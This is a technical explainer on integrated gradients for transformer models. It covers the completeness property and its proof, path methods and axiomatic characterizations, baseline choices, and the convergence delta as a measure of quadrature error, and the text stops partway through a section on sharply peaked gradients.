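# Completeness and the convergence delta in integrated gradients for transformers

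## Integrated gradients and the parts of a transformer it passes through

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It compares the network's output on an input with its output on a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the input's features. These features are pixels in an image and, ultimately, words in a text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method on image, text and chemistry models, and researchers have since applied it to transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models.

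In exact mathematics, the shares that integrated gradients assigns sum to the difference in output. This property, called completeness, is part of the method's appeal. A computer can only approximate each share, so the total is usually off by some amount, called the convergence delta.

### What one gradient misses

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed to an output. Sundararajan and colleagues define that number relative to a baseline because people assign blame the same way, by considering what would have happened without the cause.

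The candidate for such a number that requires the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every feature. *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the open-source attribution library Captum, describes this as a first-order Taylor expansion at the input. The expansion replaces the network with a linear model that is accurate only near that input. If the network's output rose steeply on the way from the baseline and then levelled off before the input, the linear model does not capture the rise.

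Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, a flatness usually called saturation. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output changes by 1. Since x is the only feature, it should get all the credit for that change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and multiplying it by x still gives 0.

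### The formula and its finite sum

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's output, a single number. The input is x, the baseline is x′, and the subscript i marks one feature of each. The variable α is the position on the line between them, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The fraction is the gradient of F with respect to feature i at that position. Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line. The attribution is this average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

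In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With many features, the attributions also sum to F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Nobody can solve this integral on paper for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points, the steps:

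$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\mathrm{approx}}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. With m = 5, the saturated example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of the true value of 1. With m = 25, the sum is 0.96 because the more closely spaced points locate the bend at x = 1 more precisely.

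The number of steps varies widely between studies. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps approximated the integral to within 5% in most of their work, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they call highly nonlinear. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* class defaults to 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them unequally. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), an evaluation of vision-language models, used 8 steps. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the remaining five in its final calculation.

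### Why the path runs between embeddings

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an integer from a fixed vocabulary. These integers are discrete, and Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the company's explanation library, points out that a model's output cannot be differentiated with respect to a discrete input. The model's first layer is a lookup table that replaces each token with a learned vector of real numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can be interpolated, so the line runs from the baseline's embeddings to the input's embeddings, with the same α at every position in the text.

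The drawback is that the intermediate points on the path are not word embeddings. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that the model never learned to handle such vectors, so its gradients there may mean little. They measured how far the points lie from the nearest real word embedding. On DistilBERT, a small transformer for text classification, the average distance was 0.344 for the straight line and about 0.23 for their own paths, which bend towards real words. Their paths also did better on most of their tests of explanation quality. It is less clear that the shorter distance is the reason, because the correlation between distance and one of those tests ranged from 1.00 to −0.68 depending on the model and dataset, and each coefficient was computed from only three methods.

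Integrated gradients on embeddings returns one attribution per coordinate, which means 768 for each token in DistilBERT. Individual coordinate scores aren't useful to readers, so the usual practice is to sum them for each token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which presents a protocol for testing attribution methods on text classifiers, uses an equivalent formula, the dot product of a token's averaged gradient with the difference between its embedding and the baseline embedding. Summing by token only regroups the terms, so the total attribution stays the same, as Seldon notes. But it can hide cancellation, since a token can score near zero either because none of its coordinates mattered or because large positive and negative attributions offset each other.

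Many published heat maps involve a further step that does change the total. Captum's tutorial on a question-answering model, *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, divides the token scores by their Euclidean norm before plotting them. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* takes absolute values and reports each token's fraction. Both methods produce readable pictures, but the resulting numbers no longer sum to F(x) − F(x′), so anyone checking the sum has to use the raw scores.

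### Baselines

The line starts at the baseline x′, which also affects the total, because the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal. They also want its output to be near zero, so that the attributions sum to roughly F(x).

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the zero vector at every position as the baseline for text. Training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the paper treats zero as the limit for a word of no importance. It acknowledges that an all-zero text is not a valid input. Captum also uses zero when the user supplies no baseline.

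The other common baseline uses the embedding of the padding token, the filler that brings texts of different lengths to the same length. Sanyal and Ren use it, as do the Seldon and Captum tutorials. Seldon's code replaces only the ordinary words with padding and leaves special tokens, such as the markers at the start and end of a sentence, unchanged. A special token's attribution is therefore exactly zero, because its embedding is the same in the input and the baseline.

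BERT-type transformers, such as DistilBERT, also have a mask token, which replaces randomly chosen words that the model has to predict during training. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared the model's output on texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, so masks came much closer to the near-zero ideal. At one token, the outputs were almost the same (1.36 and 1.40). The mask also appears throughout training, which is another reason to use it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build on this by training their model with masking, partly so that it learns a representation of "no information at this position". GPT-style models, which only predict the next token, usually have no mask token, and for those Sinha Roy and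 Kundu suggest zero or padding.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that these choices look uninformative to people but may not be uninformative to the model. His baseline is the input on which the model is most undecided, meaning its output probabilities have the highest entropy. Tan developed it on toy tables and images. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, adopted it for BERT and its relative RoBERTa. This baseline fits poorly with the near-zero rule, at least where F is a probability, because a fully undecided four-way classifier gives every class 0.25.

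There is no agreement on which baseline is best. Completeness doesn't settle the matter either, because it holds for all of them.

### One token's route through a transformer

One of Seldon's examples is the sentence "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", which a DistilBERT classifier labels negative. The token "dislike" gets a positive attribution towards that label. This can only happen if a change in the token's embedding passes through the whole network to the output.

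The embedding, usually with a second vector added to encode the position in the text, is the starting value of the **residual stream**. This is the running vector at each token position, and every later block adds its output to it. Blocks come in two kinds, and a layer of the network has one of each:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

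An attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes positive weights that sum to 1 over the positions it can attend to, then adds the weighted mix of their contents to the stream. In a next-token model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. DistilBERT's classifier takes its input from the final vector at the start marker, so "dislike" can affect the label only through attention. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to every coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix.

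Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector after any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. Influence can therefore pass through a given block or go around it.

LN in the formula stands for **layer normalization**. It takes a vector h with d coordinates, subtracts their mean μ, and divides by their spread:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

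Here σ² is the variance of the coordinates, ε is a small constant (10⁻⁵, say) that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. Ignoring γ and β, the operation removes overall size, so (3, −3) and (6, −6) both come out as almost exactly (1, −1). But a very small vector such as (0.001, −0.001) comes out as about (0.30, −0.30) when ε is 10⁻⁵, because ε is then ten times the variance. BERT-type models normalize after each addition instead of before each block, and many recent models, including Llama, skip the subtraction of the mean.

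After the last layer, a next-token model applies one more normalization and multiplies the resulting vector y by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write this as z = Wy. The entries of z are the **logits**, one raw score for each possible next token. **Softmax** turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

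A classifier ends in the same way, with one row per label.

F has to be a single number, so the user must choose between a logit and a probability. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses the logit of the predicted token, whereas Seldon's tutorial uses the probability of the label. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the probability flattens when the model is confident, as in the ReLU example. Logits don't flatten like this, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so a token can receive attribution for raising a logit without making the prediction any more likely.

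### When the scores do not add up

Each of the m points in the finite sum passes through this entire route, which includes dozens of normalizations and softmaxes, so the gradient can change a great deal from one point to the next. Makino and colleagues report that completeness often fails in practice for this reason. The number of steps needed varies by model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) covers settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and reports that the delta barely changed beyond about 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. The delta was more erratic for a Qwen model, and the setting chosen for that model was 1,000 steps.

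Scores can also be made to add up to F(x) − F(x′) by construction. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a probability among the layers of a transformer. Its estimator credits each step with the change in output observed across that step, so the total matches for any number of steps, even one. A match is therefore easy to get. If the scores do not add up, there could be several causes, and the mismatch may or may not matter.

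## The completeness property

Written as an equation, completeness is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The equation holds for almost any network, but it settles very little about the individual scores.

### The proof

Follow the model's output along the straight line from baseline to input, and write it as a function of the position α alone:

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

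At the two ends, g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The sum of the attributions is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) &= \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \\
&= \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \\
&= \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha \\
&= g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').
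\end{aligned}$$

The first line sums the definition over all features. The second moves the sum inside the integral, which is valid because the number of features is finite. The third uses the chain rule. When α increases by a tiny amount, feature i changes by x_i − x′_i times that amount, which changes the output by the feature's change times its gradient. Adding these output changes over all features and dividing by the increase in α gives the slope of g. The last line follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slope of g gives its total change.

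By the third line, the separate features are combined into a single function of one variable, so the total no longer depends on which feature caused which part of the change.

### Why kinks usually do no harm

The proof works only if g has a slope at almost every α (all but a set of total length zero) and integrating that slope gives the change in g. Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

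They prove completeness under two stricter conditions. F must be Lipschitz continuous, which means the output never changes by more than some constant times the distance the input moves. F must also be differentiable at almost every point on the path, not just at almost every point in the input space.

Transformers rarely violate either condition. Softmax is smooth, and so is layer normalization, because ε keeps its denominator above zero. Activation functions such as ReLU introduce kinks, but a path normally crosses a kink at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. For example, the saturated function in the previous section has a kink halfway along the path, and its exact attribution is still 1.

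The difficult case is a path that runs along a kink. Lerma and Lucas give the example max(x₁, x₂). On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two features are always equal, so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point of the path. Deep learning libraries still return a gradient there, because they compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies a fixed convention at kinks. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proves that, for the usual building blocks of neural networks, these gradients obey the chain rule at almost every point of any reasonable curve, even one that follows a kink. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (Traoré, 2026) proves the same chain rule for gradients taken piece by piece from any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces.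 The third line of the proof therefore still holds.

The individual scores are less reliable, because, as Traoré notes, the gradient at a kink depends on how the program represents the function. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. With the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the attributions on the diagonal are (0, 1) for the first version and (1, 0) for the second. Both sum to 1, as completeness requires, but they assign the whole amount to different features. With real-valued embeddings, a path would follow a kink like this only by coincidence, so the problem is mostly theoretical.

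### Different paths, same total

Nothing in the proof depends on the line being straight. For any path γ that leads from the baseline to the input, the attribution becomes

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

and the same argument applies with g(α) = F(γ(α)). Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. All of them are complete, but they can divide the credit very differently.

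The function F = x₁x₂ shows this. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight path both features equal α, so each attribution is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. A second path raises x₁ to 1 while x₂ stays at 0, then raises x₂ to 1. While x₁ changes, its gradient is 0, so its attribution is 0. While x₂ changes, x₁ is already 1, so the gradient for x₂ is 1 and its attribution is 1. The attributions are (1/2, 1/2) on the straight path and (0, 1) on the second, and both pairs sum to 1.

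Lerma and Lucas interpret the same example geometrically, with the path as a curve inside the unit square. The attribution of x₁ is the area under the curve and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it, so a suitable curve can produce any split between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The scores can leave that range if the path takes a detour. Suppose the path first goes around the edge of the square, from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then runs straight to (1, 1). The loop adds 1 to the attribution for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the attribution for x₂, so the attributions are (3/2, −1/2). They still sum to 1, but x₂ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

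The fact that attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) is not a reason to prefer the straight line to the paths through real word embeddings that Sanyal and Ren proposed. Such a reason has to come from other requirements.

### What singles out the straight path

The straight path comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, participants divide the cost of a project, and F gives that cost as a function of how much each participant demands. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 method raises all demands proportionally from zero and charges each participant, per unit demanded, the average marginal cost along the way. Integrated gradients uses the same calculation with a model's output in place of the project's cost.

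Economists also had other complete methods. One of them, Shapley–Shubik, switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. For x₁x₂, it gives the same result as integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line between these points, integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature 1/2. They concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation, since n features have n! orders.

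The original case for the straight path had two stages. Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy these four axioms:

- **Completeness.**
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- **Dummy,** also called sensitivity(b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

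"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that the straight path is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes F. They should get equal scores whenever they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input.

Both stages have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the first claim rests on a theorem from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand grows and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks, and without them, methods that use paths with detours, like the loop above, also satisfy the four axioms. They repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values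 towards their input values. For smooth models, this leaves exactly the methods that use a monotone path, on which each feature moves in only one direction, and averages of those methods.

Lerma and Lucas construct paths that are straight whenever two features have equal values at both endpoints and curved otherwise. The symmetry axiom applies only in the first case, so these paths satisfy it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves symmetry for a path that adapts to the model to reduce noise. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats the claim that only the straight path is symmetric for every function, but adds that other paths can be symmetric for a particular function.

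*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides the missing characterizations. Each row of the table lists a set of requirements that only integrated gradients meets.

| Distinctive idea | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | one monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
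| Symmetric monotonicity | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Products of powers | a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value, as when investors divide a return in proportion to the money each put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this looks more sensible for investors than for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope in one model is never above another feature's slope in a second model, the first feature's credit per unit of change is not above the second's. For ReLU networks, this row needs either non-decreasing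 positivity as well or a version of the slope condition that works without derivatives.

The uniqueness result in the last row starts from simple cases. One example is F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline and both features at 2, which gives an output of 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁ because x₁ appears 100 times in the product, whereas the Shapley method splits the output evenly. Completeness follows from the requirements in this row, although it isn't one of them. The result applies to analytic functions and extends to ReLU networks through a limit. As the smooth curves that replace each ReLU become sharper, the attributions converge to those of the original network, provided the path does not run along a kink.

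Most of these axioms treat each coordinate as a meaningful quantity, like dollars or degrees, but a single coordinate of an embedding usually has no meaning of its own. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a LessWrong post subtitled "Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method", proposes an axiom better suited to the inside of a network. If the coordinate system is rotated so that the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis should get all the credit, because the vector has no component along any other. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path satisfies this axiom. The proof starts from the same cost-sharing theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues use, so it also needs something like non-decreasing positivity.

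Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and argue that every attribution method has built-in assumptions, such as the baseline and the path. Even when the scores satisfy completeness, the user has still chosen a baseline and a path.

### Giving completeness up

Some variants of integrated gradients drop completeness on purpose. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, put a weight w(α) inside the integral, so that some stretches of the path count for more than others. The attributions then sum to

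$$\int_0^1 w(\alpha)\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

which in general differs from F(x) − F(x′) unless the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. The aim was to reduce noise and to bring out features that matter on one part of the path, and the paper tries this on brain scans.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) arrives at such a weight in a different way. The method draws the baseline at random from the line between x′ and x, computes integrated gradients from there, and averages over the draws. A baseline at position s collects gradients only between s and 1, so the gradient at position α counts exactly when s is at most α. Its weight is the probability of drawing such a baseline, which is α for uniform draws.

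The scores still sum exactly to F(x) minus the average output over the random baselines. For x₁x₂ with uniform draws, each feature gets the integral of α², or 1/3. The total is 2/3, and the average output along the line is 1/3. A program that compares this total with F(x) − F(x′) will report a gap of 1/3 however many steps it uses, even though the computation is correct.

The method depends less on the model's exact output at one artificial baseline. It takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients, because a single weighted sum replaces the random draws. The main claim is that uniform draws cut the variance of each score to a third if the gradients along the path contain random errors that are independent from point to point. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this factor in 1,000 trials on each of three small functions. However, they added exactly this kind of noise to the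 gradients, so the trials check the algebra but provide little evidence about the gradients of a real network.

The comparison also omits the fact that the weight shrinks the scores. For a constant gradient, the score falls to 50% but the standard deviation falls only to about 58%, so the noise grows relative to the score. The method does better when the gradient is concentrated near the input. But in the saturated example, where the whole rise happens in the first half of the path, it reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.25.

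### Should attributions be complete?

Apollo Research's post lists completeness among its standard requirements without defending it separately. The defence comes in the comments. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. To understand the circuits inside a network, researchers need a number for how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next.
2. The relation between the two is usually nonlinear, so this number has to come from a principled rule that simple counterexamples don't defeat.
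3. Such a rule has to produce normalized scores. Scores without any bound are not really attributions.
4. The natural total is the value of the later feature, measured from a baseline.

If all four hold, the scores should sum to that value. (The post sometimes takes the baseline value to be zero for simplicity. It notes that this fails for a sigmoid, whose output at 0 is 0.5.)

One commenter rejects the conclusion, arguing that nobody needs completeness, that no sensible method can provide it, and that the same is true of dividing credit in general, as in human decisions. For example, with the function x₁x₂, setting either feature back to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0. In that sense each feature is responsible for the whole output, so this test gives each a score of 1, for a sum of 2. Scores of 1/2 each satisfy completeness but do not match the effect of removing either feature.

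Someone replied by asking whether the commenter would also reject Shapley values, which divide a fixed total too. The objection does apply to them, but someone who distrusts all division of credit can accept that. The other reply, offered with little confidence, is the third premise, which supports only something weaker than completeness. For F = 100x₁ − 99x₂ and the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives scores of 100 and −99. They sum to 1, but each is far larger in magnitude, because completeness fixes the total without bounding the individual scores. Dividing the scores by their Euclidean norm, as in Captum's plots, bounds them but breaks completeness.

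Completeness gives the scores a unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that it gives meaning to a score's size and sign, because each score is the amount by which a feature raised or lowered the output. This is useful when the output is a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums. They also report that, in a chemistry model, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. These percentages would mean little without a common total. A ranking is enough for someone who only wants to know which words mattered most, so the case for completeness is much weaker there.

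Apollo Research's practice fits this reading. The team averages attributions over a dataset by taking their root mean square, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. In its post, the team acknowledges that these averages no longer satisfy completeness but calls them workable.

Completeness can also conflict with the requirement that scores depend only on the model's local behavior. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) considers piecewise linear models and a loose form of completeness, in which the scores and the input together determine the output. In general, no method can satisfy this while making its scores depend only on the weights and bias of the linear piece containing the input. A piece with n features has n weights and a bias, and n scores cannot represent all n + 1 numbers. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but its scores change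 with the input even within a single piece.

### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and faithfulness

Completeness alone does not imply sensitivity(a), which requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. For example, a rule that always credits the first word of a text with the entire change is complete, but it fails sensitivity(a) when only the second word differs. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity(a), but Lundstrom and colleagues add the condition that unchanged features must get zero, as they do on every monotone path. Sensitivity(a) does not imply completeness either, because doubling every integrated-gradients score preserves sensitivity(a) but breaks completeness.

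Implementation invariance is independent of completeness as well. A plain gradient has it without being complete. For the reverse, Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT, an older method, replaces each gradient inside the network with a ratio of finite changes. Its standard rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Each pair sums to 1, but DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how the network implements the function.

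Completeness does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which attributions match what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture. Completeness holds equally for a trained network and for one with random weights. Dividing F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the words of a text is complete for every model, even one whose output depends only on the last word. If integrated gradients is more faithful than an equal split, that is because its scores come from the model's gradients, not because they sum to F(x) − F(x′).

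## The convergence delta as a measure of numerical error

The proof of completeness applies to the exact integral, but software computes a finite sum. The convergence delta is the amount by which the computed attributions miss the total they should reach:

$$\delta = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{\mathrm{approx}}(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

Captum uses this definition. After computing the attributions, it runs the model on the baseline and the input, then subtracts the difference between the two outputs from the sum of the attributions. δ is therefore positive when the attributions add up to more than this difference and negative when they add up to less. In the saturated example from the first section, δ is −0.2 with five steps, which gave 0.8 instead of 1, and −0.04 with 25 steps.

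Captum returns one δ per example, so a batch of 32 texts has 32 values. Averaging the signed values can hide errors, because a δ of 0.3 for one text and −0.3 for another average to zero. Taking absolute values first is safer.

Captum's δ is meaningless as a measure of numerical error when users request the average gradients alone, without the factor x_i − x′_i, because the library still computes δ with the same formula. In the saturated example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the output changes by 1, so δ would be −0.5 even if the integral were computed exactly.

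### One integral for all the features

Every feature has its own integral, and a 100-token text in DistilBERT has 76,800 features. Their errors nevertheless combine into the error of a single integral. To see this, write the finite sum in a general form, with points α₁ to α_m on the path and a weight w_k for each point. Adding up the computed attributions gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{\mathrm{approx}}(x) &= \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \\
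&= \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \\
&= \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(\alpha_k).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line swaps the order of two finite sums, and the third is the chain rule from the proof of completeness. As before, g(α) is the model's output at position α. Since F(x) − F(x′) is the exact integral of g′,

$$\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g'(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

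The right-hand side is the quadrature error for g′, the error from replacing its integral with a weighted sum. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this identity for evenly spaced points and a continuously differentiable F in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. Their paper is about graph neural networks, but the theorem does not depend on that. The argument also works for any other choice of points, as long as all features share the same points and weights. The identity still holds when F has kinks, provided completeness does too.

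The number of features doesn't by itself affect δ. A long text has a larger δ than a short one only if its g′ is larger or harder to integrate. Each attribution has its own error, and δ is the sum of those errors, which can partly cancel.

The error in numerical integration normally has to be estimated, because the exact integral is unknown. With integrated gradients, two forward passes give the exact total of the attributions, so the error in the computed total can be measured directly.

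### Five ways to place the points

Captum offers five quadrature rules, which are easiest to compare on a small example. If F = x₁x₂x₃ and all three features go from 0 to 1, then g(α) = α³, g′(α) = 3α², and the exact total is 1.

| Rule | Points | Computed total | δ | Doubling m, for smooth g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 | 0.855 | −0.145 | roughly halves δ |
| Right endpoint | 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 | 1.155 | +0.155 | roughly halves δ |
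| Midpoint | 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | roughly quarters δ |
| Trapezoid | 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 1.005 | +0.005 | roughly quarters δ |
| Gauss–Legendre | ten uneven points | 1 | 0 | can remove nearly all of δ |

The first two rules cut the path into m equal pieces and use the value of g′ at one end of each piece. If g′ changes steadily across a piece, its value at the right end differs from its average there by half the change. Each piece has width 1/m, and the changes over all pieces add up to g′(1) − g′(0), so for the right-endpoint rule

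$$\delta \approx \frac{g'(1) - g'(0)}{2m}.$$

In the example this is 3/20 = 0.15, close to the actual 0.155. The left-endpoint rule has the same error with the opposite sign. The formula also explains the negative δ in the saturated example, where the slope is lower at the input than at the baseline.

The trapezoid rule averages the left-endpoint and right-endpoint results, so their main errors cancel. The midpoint rule achieves the same by sampling each piece at its centre, where a steadily changing g′ equals its average. Only the curvature of g′ is left:

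$$\delta_{\text{trapezoid}} \approx \frac{g''(1) - g''(0)}{12m^2}, \qquad \delta_{\text{midpoint}} \approx -\frac{g''(1) - g''(0)}{24m^2}$$

Two libraries that reuse Captum's code for these rules implement the trapezoid rule slightly differently. In tdhook and in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, the m points are 1/(m − 1) apart, but each interior point has weight 1/m and each endpoint has half that. The weights therefore add up to (m − 1)/m instead of 1. Even for a linear model, where every other rule is exact, the total is too small by a fraction 1/m, or 2% at 50 steps. For α³ with ten points, the total is about 0.906. Captum's trapezoid option presumably does the same. Multiplying the attributions by m/(m − 1) corrects the weights.

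Gauss–Legendre quadrature places and weights m points so that the sum is exact for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. Two points, at about 0.211 and 0.789 with weight 1/2 each, are therefore enough to integrate 3α² exactly. For other functions smooth enough for polynomials to approximate well, the error eventually falls by a roughly constant factor with each extra point, which is much faster than 1/m or 1/m².

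Feng and colleagues change the model so that the integral can be computed exactly. They build a graph network in which the nonlinear function is z + θz², with a learned θ, and the normalization multiplies by learned constants instead of dividing by a spread computed from the data. The output is then a polynomial in α along the path. With L such blocks, g′ has degree at most 2^L − 1, so 2^(L−1) Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly. For their four-block network, that is eight points, and the error did drop to the level of rounding. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary transformers, because neither softmax nor layer normalization is a polynomial. Even for this design, the computation grows quickly with depth, since each additional block doubles the number of points.

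### When the slope has a narrow peak

All of these rates describe what happens once the points are close together compared with the distance over which g′ changes. Before that, they can be badly wrong. Suppose the model's output jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 early on the path:

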